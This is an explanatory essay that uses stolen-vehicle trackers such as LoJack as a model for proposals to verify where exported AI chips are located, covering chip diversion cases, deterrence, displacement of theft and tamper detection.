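# Stolen-vehicle trackers as a model for verifying the location of AI chips

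## Who holds the device and who needs to know where it is

A stolen-vehicle tracker is a small radio device that helps police, or a recovery company working with them, find a stolen car. LoJack, the best-known American make, went into service in 1986. In the past few years, researchers and lawmakers in the United States have proposed something similar for AI chips. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to train and run large AI models. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Sending an advanced AI chip from the United States to China requires a government licence, but smugglers have sent them without one. Under the proposals, exported chips would report their location so that officials could tell when one had gone somewhere it should not.

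Both kinds of tracker have to work while someone other than the party tracking the hardware has it, but the holders differ. A car thief had no say in fitting the tracker and often does not know whether the car has one. A data centre operator would know about the tracker from the seller or from the law, and may be the party whose honesty it is meant to check. Some of what makes a vehicle tracker work may carry over to data centres, but some of it may work only when the holder is a thief.

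### A car with a LoJack unit

The original LoJack system, which ran in the United States for almost forty years, used ground radio rather than satellites. A technician hid the unit in the car, and the company then recorded the unit's serial number against the vehicle identification number (VIN), which identifies the car in official records. The pairing was permanent, and LoJack told customers they could not move a unit to their next car. From then on, the unit stayed in receiving mode. It drew a little power from the car's battery and had a backup battery of its own.

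When an owner reports a stolen car to the local police, an officer enters the VIN in the national database of stolen vehicles, part of the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Nlets' *General Information*, the technical notes of the network that carries messages between American police agencies, describes how LoJack used these entries. State police computers passed each new theft entry to LoJack's system, which compared the VIN with its list of equipped cars. If the VIN matched, the system told the police agency that the car had a LoJack unit, checked the national database for the car's status, and sent an activation command.

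A radio base station near the scene of the theft broadcast that command. State and local public safety bodies ran these stations under licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator. The FCC's 2005 order on LoJack's use of its frequency, *Request for Partial Waiver of Section 90.20(e)(6) of the Commission’s Rules*, briefly describes the arrangement. Once activated, the unit in the car transmitted in bursts. FCC rules allowed one 200-millisecond burst every ten seconds, or every second while police were tracking the car.

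A patrol car with LoJack equipment picked up the signal when it was within range, and its display showed the signal's strength, its direction and a five-character reply code. An officer who looked up the code got the theft report, which identified the car. The look-up also made the unit transmit more often, so it was easier to follow. If no further query came within a set time, the rate dropped again. The officers followed the signal to the car. When police cleared the theft report, the system switched the transmitter off.

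Tracking could be quick in Massachusetts, the first state to use the system. Clede (1988) reported in *Lo-Jack* that patrol cars received the signal from five to seven miles away and that recoveries up to April 1988 took 90 minutes on average, a figure that excludes cars police never found. Clede added that high-speed chases became less likely because thieves did not know they were being followed. LoJack later put the range at under five miles and told the regulator that police finished most tracking within hours, according to the FCC's *Request for Partial Waiver of Section 90.20(e)(6)* (2014).

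This sequence began only after the owner noticed the loss and told the police. The basic unit sent no routine reports. The FCC confined the frequency to recovering stolen vehicles and expressly excluded general-purpose tracking. In 2005 it made an exception for cargo and hazardous materials, again only when law enforcement did the tracking.

The system also needed the police to build their part of it. In 2005 it covered 22 states and the District of Columbia, and a unit out of range of a base station could not receive its activation command. LoJack asked for permission to activate units anywhere in the country through the mobile phone network. The FCC refused to grant this by waiver, because federal agencies shared the frequency and needed to know where to expect transmissions.

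LoJack's records could not show who owned a car after its first owner sold it. The company told the FCC in 2013 that most cars still carrying its older units after 2019 would no longer belong to their first owners, and that it had no way to identify or contact the new ones. The tracker could still work after a sale because theft reports were matched by the car's number rather than the owner's name.

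The US radio network closed on 26 March 2026. LoJack (2026) advised police departments to disconnect their dashboard displays and move to LoJack LE, a GPS-based platform. CalAmp, which used to own the American business, says in its *Notice Regarding Legacy LoJack* that services outside the United States continue. A current GPS tracker works out its own position from satellite signals and sends it over a mobile phone network. Under the procedure in LoJack's *Your Partner in Stolen Vehicle Recovery*, the owner files a police report and passes it to the company through an app. The company's staff then locate the car and work with the police, who can also follow it themselves in LoJack LE.

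The owner still starts the process, but newer trackers differ from the old unit in two ways that matter for AI chips. The old unit held no information about its own position, so police worked it out from the direction and strength of the signal they received. A GPS unit measures its own position and reports it, and the recipients have to rely on that report. A unit with a mobile connection can also report at any time, whether or not anyone has declared a theft, so the same hardware can serve for recovery or for continuous monitoring.

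### AI chips and how they go astray

Manufacturers mount AI chips in servers, and data centres link many servers together, because training a large model takes far more computation than one chip can supply. The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Exporters now need a licence from the Commerce Department to send such chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong, even when shipping them from a third country. The official reason is that the hardware could add significantly to another country's military potential. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons among the worrying uses.

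Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. In the basic scheme, a company in a third country orders the hardware as if for itself, takes delivery, and passes it on. The sale may look proper because the export rules depend on where the chip ends up and who uses it.

The largest documented example concerns servers that press reports identify as products of Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the case against three people that federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in that company's name. The manufacturer shipped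 the servers to Taiwan and on to the buyer, which sent them to China with the help of a logistics firm. False documents named the buyer as the end user. Willy Sun, an outside broker, allegedly helped arrange the scheme. Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth were diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

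The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department also carried out an inspection. According to the Justice Department, the accused set out thousands of dummy servers for the auditors, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China, and later used some of the same replicas to try to pass the government's inspection. An inspector who counts machines in a warehouse and reads their serial numbers learns only that objects with the right labels are there. A report from the chip itself might help establish whether they are the machines listed on the export papers.

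Sun, one of the three, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Economic Review in *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The details above remain allegations against the other two. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a similar but smaller case, in which prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand.

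The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has to catch such schemes. It sees licence applications and shipping papers and can send inspectors, but it receives no data from the chips themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says officials have no accurate and reliable way to learn where exported chips are in use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says the same of both officials and exporters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, a Senate inquiry also found that BIS was badly short of resources and depended on chipmakers' voluntary compliance.

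People disagree about whether chipmakers could do better. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after sale. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips himself, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. The independent experts Reuters consulted agreed with him. The positions are closer than they sound, since a company can lack a working system for locating its chips while selling chips that could support one. A House committee approved a bill demanding more of chipmakers a week after the Super Micro charges, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

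### Four roles, three cases

Tracking a device involves four roles, and the parties who fill them can have different interests. The *owner* has legal title to the device. The *holder* has physical control of it at a given time. The *monitored party* is the person or organisation whose conduct the location reports are meant to check. The *verifier* relies on the reports. One company can fill several of these roles at once, and what a tracker has to withstand depends largely on how the roles are combined.

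With a stolen car, the owner and the verifier are on the same side, because the owner wants the car back and the police want to find it. The thief is both the holder and the monitored party, but has no right to the car or to know what is in it, and nobody needs the thief's cooperation.

Tracking is even easier for a company that tracks its own chips. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not respond to the agency's request for comment. Tom's Hardware describes the purpose as protection against theft and other security breaches. Google is the owner, holder and verifier of these chips unless a chip is stolen, and it runs the buildings, networks and servers through which any location report would pass. Supporters of chip tracking can fairly cite this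 as evidence that tracking is technically possible. It is much weaker evidence that tracking would work against an unwilling holder, because Google is usually tracking chips that it holds itself.

That may be changing slightly. Mukherjee, in *Google pushes its AI chips into rival data centres, challenging Nvidia*, reported that Google had started placing its chips in smaller cloud providers' data centres. A chip there can be held by a company other than the one that most wants to keep track of it, though the host is still a business partner that could lose its contract.

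A data-centre operator outside the United States buys exported AI chips, installs them in its own building and runs them. The operator owns and holds the chips, and is also the party being monitored. The verifier, which might be the chipmaker or BIS, owns nothing in the building and relies on the terms of the chips' export.

| | Stolen car | A company's own chips | Exported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
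| Owner | Motorist | The company | Usually the operator |
| Holder | Thief | The company, until a theft | Operator |
| Monitored party | Thief | Possible thieves, inside or outside the company | Operator |
| Verifier | Police and recovery company | The company's security staff | Chipmaker or export-control agency |
| Does the holder know of the tracker? | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Who notices the loss first? | Owner | The company | Possibly nobody |

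The last row of the table causes the most trouble for the comparison. The LoJack process starts when an owner finds the car missing. When an operator diverts its own chips, or buys them in order to divert them, there is no victim to file a report. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the buyer took part in the deception, so a tracker that transmits only after a theft report would never have transmitted. The verifier needs location reports that don't depend on a complaint, and a record to compare them with. IAPS suggests a central chip registry, which might hold each chip's identity, purchaser and declared location. That is more than LoJack's list had to hold, and unlike a VIN, a chip's purchaser and location change over its life.

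The verifier also needs less precision than the police do. Police looking for a stolen car have to reach the car itself, and LoJack advertises accuracy of four feet. An export-control agency can do a good deal if it knows only which country a chip is in. Tim Fist, a co-author of the 2024 CNAS report, told Reuters that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the hardware is overseas. Fist expected even a country-level location to separate the chips that are very likely where they should be from those that deserve an investigation. The chip problem is easier in this respect. Suggested methods time a chip's replies to a distant server, which gives only a rough location.

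An honest operator may welcome location verification, particularly if the alternative is a broad ban on chip sales to its country. Brass and Aarne stress that the mechanisms they discuss would let chip owners make checkable claims about roughly where their chips are, without permitting intrusive one-sided monitoring. The same operator could also have chips stolen and, like the owner of a stolen car, would then want to know where they are. IAPS lists finding stolen chips among the uses of location data.

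People at the same company can also have opposing roles, so the company's name alone is not enough to identify its role. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's compliance team was acting as a verifier while, according to prosecutors, one of the company's co-founders was working to deceive that team.

### How determined the holder is

Researchers who study protections on chips usually begin by asking what kind of opponent the protection must face. In the CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings, and Brass and Aarne apply the same terms to location verification. An "adversary" here is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation.

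*Minimally adversarial* attackers spend little on attacks and are very averse to discovery. The IAPS study's example is US technology companies, and the natural application is domestic regulation. Brass and Aarne think fairly insecure location checks will probably be enough here, because such a company can gain only a limited amount from cheating and faces punishment if caught.

*Covertly adversarial* attackers will put substantial resources into defeating a mechanism but want to avoid being caught. Brass and Aarne give the examples of international shell companies and companies with suspicious ties to adversarial governments, naming the Chinese technology group Huawei and the Russian internet company VK. They judge that a system facing such opponents needs exceptionally secure software, hardware or both. The conduct alleged in the Super Micro case seems to fit this category, because staging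 thousands of replica servers takes money and would be pointless for people who didn't mind being discovered.

*Openly adversarial* attackers, typically rogue states and their intelligence agencies, commit very large resources and do not care whether they are discovered. Protection against them therefore has to rely on technical strength alone, and the IAPS study recommends provably secure software or hardware.

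A car thief does not fit any of these three classes well. The thief usually has few resources, like the minimally adversarial company, but has already committed a serious offence and so has little more to fear from a charge of interfering with a tracker. The thief wants to avoid the arrival of the police. All three classes also describe someone who knows that a mechanism exists and is deciding whether to attack it, whereas the thief may never face that decision.

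The difference helps the chip verifier in one way. A data-centre operator has a known name and address and a business to protect, and usually wants to buy more chips. The threat of exposure can therefore deter an operator even where the technical barrier is imperfect, while it does little to deter an unidentified thief. But it works only if the operator cares about exposure and the system would in fact expose them.

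Vehicle trackers have benefited from holders who often don't know about the device, want to get rid of the car quickly, and lack the skills and equipment to deal with a tracker. The operator of exported chips knows what it has bought, can keep the hardware in its own building for years, and may have a great deal of money. The buyer in the Super Micro case placed orders worth about $2.5 billion. For each feature of a vehicle tracker, from concealment to the link with the police, the question is whether it depends on the holder's ignorance, hurry or lack of resources, and how well it would work against a holder with none of these handicaps.

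## Hiding a tracker from the person who holds the device

Concealing a tracker helps the police by keeping the holder from knowing that trackers of this kind exist, that this particular device has one, or where in the device it is. A thief who has never heard of trackers takes no precautions against them. A thief who knows that some cars have trackers, but not which ones, has to treat every car as a risk. A thief who is sure that a car has a tracker still loses time if it is hard to find.

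LoJack was sold openly, but it depended on thieves not knowing which cars had a unit or where the unit was. According to *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013), the unit is about the size of a deck of cards, so it fits in many parts of a car. Its position varies from car to car, and no sticker or other outward sign reveals it. The original radio unit was also silent until activated, which helped to keep it hidden.

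Leaving off the sticker was deliberate. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, an earlier version of the same research, explains that the company sells recovery rather than deterrence. A warning on the window might put some thieves off, but it would also prompt others to act against the unit before the police arrived. A thief working at the usual pace has no time for a long search. *LoJack Corporation*, a history of the company, quotes a rule of thumb from the trade that it takes 40 seconds to steal a car and 40 minutes for a "chop shop", a workshop that dismantles stolen cars, to reduce it to parts.

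Concealment can also work against a car's own owner. In *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, Ayres (2007), a Yale law professor, recalls riding with New Haven police one night as they followed a LoJack signal to the home of the car owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used and had staged the theft with the cousin to collect the insurance money. The tracker exposed the fraud only because nobody had told the owner about it at the sale. Of all the car cases, this one is most like a dishonest chip operator's, because the legal owner was the one cheating. Ayres also suspects that owners who know about their trackers stage fewer thefts, but calls this an untested guess. If the guess is right, a tracker the owner knows about still prevents some fraud, though it will catch fewer of the people who try.

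### American cities, where any car might have a unit

If thieves can't tell which cars have a tracker, the trackers may also protect cars without one. Ayres and Levitt set out to measure this effect using LoJack in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Installing LoJack didn't make that particular car less likely to be stolen, so any fall in theft after LoJack arrived in a city benefited all motorists there.

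The data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study. Because LoJack relied on local police, it entered one market at a time and had reached 12 by the end of 1994. The researchers could therefore compare cities that had the system with cities that did not yet have it. The comparison needed care because LoJack had gone to large cities with a lot of car theft, which averaged 1.8 thefts a year per 100 residents, against 1.2 in the whole sample. The researchers also collected figures on the local economy, policing and the age of the population, all of which might affect crime.

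They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, with no appreciable change in other crimes. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives the estimate for central cities as one fewer theft a year for every three units installed. Five years after LoJack entered a market, only about 2% of cars there had a unit.

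Such a small share can matter because many car thieves steal repeatedly. If a fraction *p* of cars have trackers and a thief takes *n* cars at random, the chance of taking at least one with a tracker is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In an example from the Notre Dame slides, 3% of cars have trackers. Someone who steals a single car for a joyride then has a 3% chance of taking one with a tracker, while a chop shop has a 78% chance of receiving at least one if it handles 50 cars a year and a 95% chance if it handles 100. One signal can lead police to the whole business. According to NBER, LoJack had led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

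The researchers estimated that motorists who paid for LoJack received less than a tenth of its total benefit, with the rest going to other people in the area. They concluded that the market would supply far too few units, since buyers had little reason to pay for their neighbours' protection.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. NBER reports that theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived, but these before-and-after figures include the effect of anything else that changed in those years. LoJack also does not explain the long national decline in car theft. Farrell, of the University of Leeds, attributes three decades of falling theft rates to engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key.

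### Mexico, where thieves knew which models had one

In Mexico, Ford agreed to be LoJack's only customer for a fixed period. It installed the units free in selected new models, but only in states where the tracking network operated. The programme began with the Ford Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001 and extended to three more states in 2002. Nine models eventually took part, and Ford dealers advertised in the local media which ones they were. A thief in one of these states could therefore recognise a protected car by its make, model and year, but could not tell where in the car the unit was.

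Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of every theft reported to them across the country from 1999 to 2004, together with sales figures for each model in each state. The study compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for local trends, instead of using the usual comparison between states with LoJack and states without it. If thieves had moved from LoJack states to the others, theft would have risen in the comparison states and made LoJack look more effective than it was. Ford charged the same price nationwide, so car buyers had little opportunity to distort the result by seeking out protection.

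| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Change in thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with LoJack, covered states | 247 | −48% | −119 |
| Same models, uncovered states | 42 | +52% | +22 |
| Other models, covered states | 3,873 | −8% (not significant) | −298 (not significant) |
| Other models, uncovered states | 824 | +5% (not significant) | +42 (not significant) |

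The insurers counted a stolen car as stolen even if LoJack later recovered it, so the 48% fall means thieves made fewer attempts. But about 18% of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without coverage, a shift from protected to unprotected targets that criminologists call displacement. Theft risk for those models rose by 156% in the nearest group of uncovered states, within 320 kilometres. The estimates for states further away were positive but too uncertain to count as an effect.

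Thieves apparently kept looking for the same models in new places. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the trade in stolen parts, since a customer who needs a Windstar door can't use one from another car. The study found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models in the covered states, but it could not rule this out. It estimated that thefts of those models fell by 298, with a standard error of 236, so the plausible range includes a rise larger than the 119 thefts prevented.

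The opposite effects on unprotected owners follow from how a thief weighs the risk. In Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 paper, *B* is the price a chop shop pays for a delivered car, *P* the chance that police catch the thief first, *J* the harm to the thief of going to jail, and *C* the cost of the theft in time and equipment. Stealing the car is worthwhile if

*B*(1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*.

A tracker raises *P*. In an American city, a thief had to apply the average risk to every similar car, so each LoJack unit sold made all of them slightly less attractive to steal, which also benefited owners without LoJack. In Mexico, publicity raised *P* only for the advertised Fords. Thieves then had more reason to steal the same models in neighbouring states without coverage, particularly once parts were harder to obtain, so the trackers left owners there worse off.

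Publicity did not weaken the deterrent on the protected cars, and thieves' uncertainty about which cars were still protected may have been enough to sustain it. Ford paid for one year of the recovery service, after which only 60% of owners renewed, and nobody could tell from outside which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year on the road and 44% lower in the second. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that protecting a small share of cars may produce most of the effect, but adds that thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

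### A tracker that the law requires

A location requirement for AI chips would be at least as public as Ford's advertising. The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal, lists the export-control categories of the chips it would cover, so anyone can look up whether a chip is included. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, those chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, possibly including periodic check-ins with a server. Hiding the tracker within the hardware would add little protection, because an operator has years to search for it.

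| What the holder knows | LoJack in US cities | LoJack in Mexican Fords | Legally required chip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This device has one | No | Yes, from the model and state | Yes |
| Where it is | No | No | Probably, given time |

The Mexican programme is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that some diversion would move to chips or places the requirement does not cover. This is an inference from car theft. Nobody has measured displacement under a chip-tracking law, since the Chip Security Act was still a proposal in October 2026.

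Evidence on chip smuggling makes the inference plausible. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, traces three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi describes the buyers as adaptable and says they exploit gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. The rules also keep changing. A November rule requires licences for five more countries and limits sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under arms embargoes (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). When rules differ between places, buyers have a reason to prefer the laxer one.

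The Mexican figure of 18% should not be applied to chips. Displacement might be smaller in one respect, because a requirement built into a chip would travel with it to any country, whereas LoJack protected a car only where local antennas could pick up its signal. If the requirement covered every new chip of a given type, buyers could not avoid it by buying a new chip of that type elsewhere. But it would not cover chips sold before it took effect or chips outside the legal categories. Smugglers are also better organised than most car thieves. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

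Tavenner was interviewing Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and to make smugglers spend money on getting around it. He says this could deter some smuggling, but that how much is unknowable. The study favours a publicly known, ping-based system backed by physical inspections, so any deterrent effect would not depend on concealment.

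Such a requirement could be useful even if it only displaced smuggling. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, argues that society gains when crime moves to people who suffer less from it, even if the crime rate stays the same. He thinks private precautions can have this effect because the people with the most to lose tend to take the most precautions, whereas economists usually consider a precaution that merely moves crime to another victim a waste of money. A chip requirement would therefore achieve part of its purpose if it pushed smugglers from the newest chips to older and weaker ones, but very little if they got the same chips through another country.

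### Hidden trackers in chip shipments

US authorities have also secretly placed ordinary location trackers in shipments of AI chips, according to two people with direct knowledge quoted in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters report carried by The Citizen. The authorities chose shipments that they were already investigating and thought likely to end up in China. Five other people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. The sources said that BIS is typically involved and that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may take part.

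The technique is much older than the chip controls. According to a court decision that Reuters found, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment that Hughes Aircraft shipped in 1985 and put a tracking device in it at a Houston airport. Today, one source said, agents sometimes get a warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial, and sometimes act on administrative approval. But Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* says that tracking a company's shipments requires either a warrant or the company's consent. It cites *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court ruling on a GPS device that police had attached to a suspect's vehicle.

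These operations are more like the search for a stolen car than like a chip-tracking law. The person moving the goods is a suspect who doesn't know whether this shipment has a tracker, and the investigators don't need that person's cooperation. The manufacturer may not know either, since agents can choose whether to tell a company that isn't under suspicion and ask for its consent. Dell told Reuters it was not aware of any such government initiative. Unlike in a car theft, though, there is no owner to report the crime, so investigators have to suspect a shipment before they can track it.

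Smugglers have learned to expect the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for them. An affidavit in a US criminal case from the same month quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker. Much like American car thieves in the 1990s, these people know that trackers exist but not which goods have one. The arithmetic for chop shops could apply to them too, since someone who moves many shipments is likely to receive a tracker eventually and has to check every shipment. But a reseller with a warehouse can search for longer than a thief with a stolen car. Reuters could not establish how often investigators use trackers, and no public figures show whether they have reduced smuggling.

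A tracker hidden in a shipment can show that servers declared for Malaysia went on to China, and it can lead investigators to the people who handled them. But it covers less than chip-tracking proposals aim to, because it is not part of the chips and stops showing where they are once someone unpacks and installs the servers. An operator could use the chips properly for two years and then resell them, and the tracker would not show where they went. If investigators put trackers in every shipment, smugglers would come to expect them, and investigators would still learn only about the journey.

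### A secret feature inside the chip

One could conclude that the US government should secretly have a location feature built into every chip. Operators would then be as unaware as the car owner in New Haven. Smugglers could not favour chips without the feature, because they would not know which chips had it. The feature would also keep working after delivery, unlike a tracker that came with the shipment. While it stayed secret, the feature would probably catch more diversion than a published requirement would.

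The secret would be hard to keep, though. LoJack hid its units in different places, so a thief who found one learned little about the next car, but chips of the same model share a design, so finding the feature in one would expose it in all of them. The buyers with the most reason to look would include large companies and governments that can study the hardware for as long as they like. Officials would also risk exposing the feature each time they used its reports. The public knows about the tracker in the Hughes Aircraft crate because it appears in a court decision, and a prosecutor who relied on a chip's secret reports might also have to explain where the evidence came from.

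If a hidden tracker were discovered, it would do the most damage to relations with honest customers. A motorist who buys LoJack knows the tracker is there, but a secret one in a chip would deceive the buyer, and the great majority of buyers have no intention of smuggling. Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips* recalls the reports in 2014, based on Edward Snowden's disclosures, that the National Security Agency had been putting surveillance tools in routers bound for foreign customers. Nvidia told Gizmodo, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." If a hidden feature proved that statement false, customers would have reason to doubt everything else the company said about its chips. Some lawful customers would switch to suppliers outside American control, whose chips would have no American tracker.

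Finding a secret tracker would damage this trust even though Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors. A proven case is more harmful than a suspicion the company can deny, and most of the customers at stake are not Chinese. An open requirement would also reduce trust, and CSIS asks whether the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act would preserve confidence in American technology. But buyers would at least know what they are accepting and could have experts examine it. Secrecy looks better only if nobody ever finds the tracker, and it is unwise to assume that about hardware that will spend years in other people's buildings.

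An open system can still hide some things from the operator. BIS could publish the rules for location checks without announcing which data centre its inspectors will visit next, just as thieves in Mexico could see that a car was a Windstar but not whether its owner had renewed the tracking service. Theft of those cars stayed low when only 60% of them had an active subscription. If operators respond similarly, unpredictable inspections may have an effect without covering every site.

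## Tamper detection and keeping the tracker tied to the device

Once a holder has found a tracker, hiding it no longer helps. The hardware must then resist tampering or reveal it. Sales material doesn't always distinguish between the two. Solera's *LoJack LE*, a product page for the current American system, describes the transceiver as "hidden and tamper-resistant" without giving details. Security engineers use narrower terms, and according to Smith's *Tamper Evidence* (2011), they tend to regard "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration.

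A *tamper-resistant* device, like a safe, is hard to open or alter, which slows attackers down. A distant verifier who knows a tracker's design can estimate how much work an attack would take, but cannot tell from the resistance alone whether one has happened.

A *tamper-evident* device shows that someone has opened or altered it, like a bottle whose cap breaks away from its ring. Smith defines tamper evidence as an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe, and warns that security seals, the basic example, are often easy to defeat. The evidence stays on the device, so a verifier in another country learns nothing until someone trustworthy examines it. A photograph from the operator would not be sufficient proof, because the operator is the party being monitored.

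A *tamper-responding* device senses interference and acts on it. *Tamper Detection* (Caddy, 2011) mentions sensing it with switches on covers and sensors for light, pressure, temperature and voltage. The device can then send an alarm or erase a secret it needs to prove its identity. With an alarm, a distant verifier promptly learns what the sensor detected, provided that the message gets through. Erasure conveys less, but no message has to leave the building at the time. The device fails its next identity check, and the verifier has to work out whether someone tampered with it or it broke.

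### Alarms on cars

Thatcham Research, an insurer-funded British research centre, certifies vehicle trackers in two categories, S5 and S7. S5 is the more demanding, and insurers require it for vehicles above a certain value, according to *Thatcham Vehicle Tracking*, a page from the British tracking company Tracker.

The *Thatcham Telematic Category Transitions Guidelines* (2018) make driver identification compulsory for S5 trackers. The driver usually carries a small tag, and the tracker sends an alert if the vehicle moves without it. At the tracking company Global Telemetrics, control-centre staff then contact the owner to check that the vehicle is safe. The guidelines do not require such a monitoring centre for S5, or a way to disable the engine remotely.

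S7 does not require driver identification, and S7 units range from simple locators to trackers with several alarms. Global Telemetrics lists two alarms for both categories. One reports movement with the ignition off, which suggests towing. The other reports that the car's battery has been disconnected, and can reveal interference with the wiring or removal of a wired unit. But Tracker advertises at least one S7 unit with neither alarm, and Thatcham does not assess features beyond its criteria, so a buyer may not be able to tell from an S7 certificate alone which alarms a unit has.

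| Event | S5 unit | S7 unit | Nearest equivalent at a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car moves without the driver's tag | Alert compulsory | No alert | None, because the operator's staff are all authorised |
| Car moves with the ignition off | Alert common | Alert common | Staff move a server, for repair, resale or diversion |
| Someone disconnects the battery | Alert common | Alert common | Staff switch off a server, for maintenance or diversion |

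The European specification for testing these systems is CEN's *Road transport and traffic telematics* (2011), or CEN/TS 15213-6. It includes tests of whether the enclosure withstands water and impacts, whether the connectors withstand pulling, and how the unit performs when the car's power fails. Other tests simulate deliberate mechanical and electrical attacks. A unit that passes these has withstood a fixed set of attacks under test conditions, but a holder with enough time can look for an attack outside that set. If new technology makes a test unsuitable, testers should follow the document's intent rather than its exact wording. A companion standard, whose German edition is DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* (2013), covers how operating centres and police forces work together across borders.

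All these alarms have to be sent before the holder can stop them. A car tracker has a good chance of managing this, because taking the car sets off the alarm and the thief may not yet know the tracker is there. A data-centre operator controls the building, the power and the network the alarm depends on, and can choose when to start tampering. Sending an alarm within a second may therefore be fast enough to catch a thief but no use against an operator who has prepared.

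The car alarms also depend on the owner's help. The owner chose the unit, carries the tag and answers the control centre's call, and has no reason to lie about whether the car is safe. The tag distinguishes people who are allowed to drive the car from everyone else. In a data centre, the people who handle the servers have the operator's permission, so a similar tag would also be present during a diversion. If a sensor detected that a server had moved, the verifier would start by asking the operator, who might have sent it for repair or sold it to a smuggler.

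Neighbouring machines could detect movement in place of a motion sensor. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of Caspia Technologies, describes a technique in which nearby systems regularly contact one another, so that they can detect when one has been taken away. Tehranipoor says this shows that the machines are still together but not where they are, and that anyone who wanted to move one undetected would have to move them all. The technique would therefore be more useful against the theft of a few servers from an honest operator than against a buyer who orders a whole consignment to divert it, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

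### A holder with months and a laboratory

The operator of exported chips can study them for months, read everything the manufacturer has published and destroy a few in experiments. An alarm that has to cross the operator's own network offers little protection against this. Measures that work inside the device without sending a message are harder to defeat.

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for hardware and software that protect cryptographic secrets, gives an idea of what engineers add as the expected opponent grows stronger. NIST, the American standards agency, describes four increasing levels of security, and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises the physical requirements at each:

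- Level 1 asks only for ordinary production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence and coverings that hide the internal workings.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that detects tampering at its removable covers and doors. On detection, the device should immediately erase its unprotected secrets.
- Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure.

Erasure is the most useful of these measures when the holder controls the network, but it would be awkward for AI chips. The sensors need power even while the chip is in a crate. A false alarm from a car leads only to a phone call for its owner, but a false erasure would leave a genuine and very expensive chip unable to identify itself. The manufacturer would then need a way to give the chip a new key, and would have to protect that procedure too.

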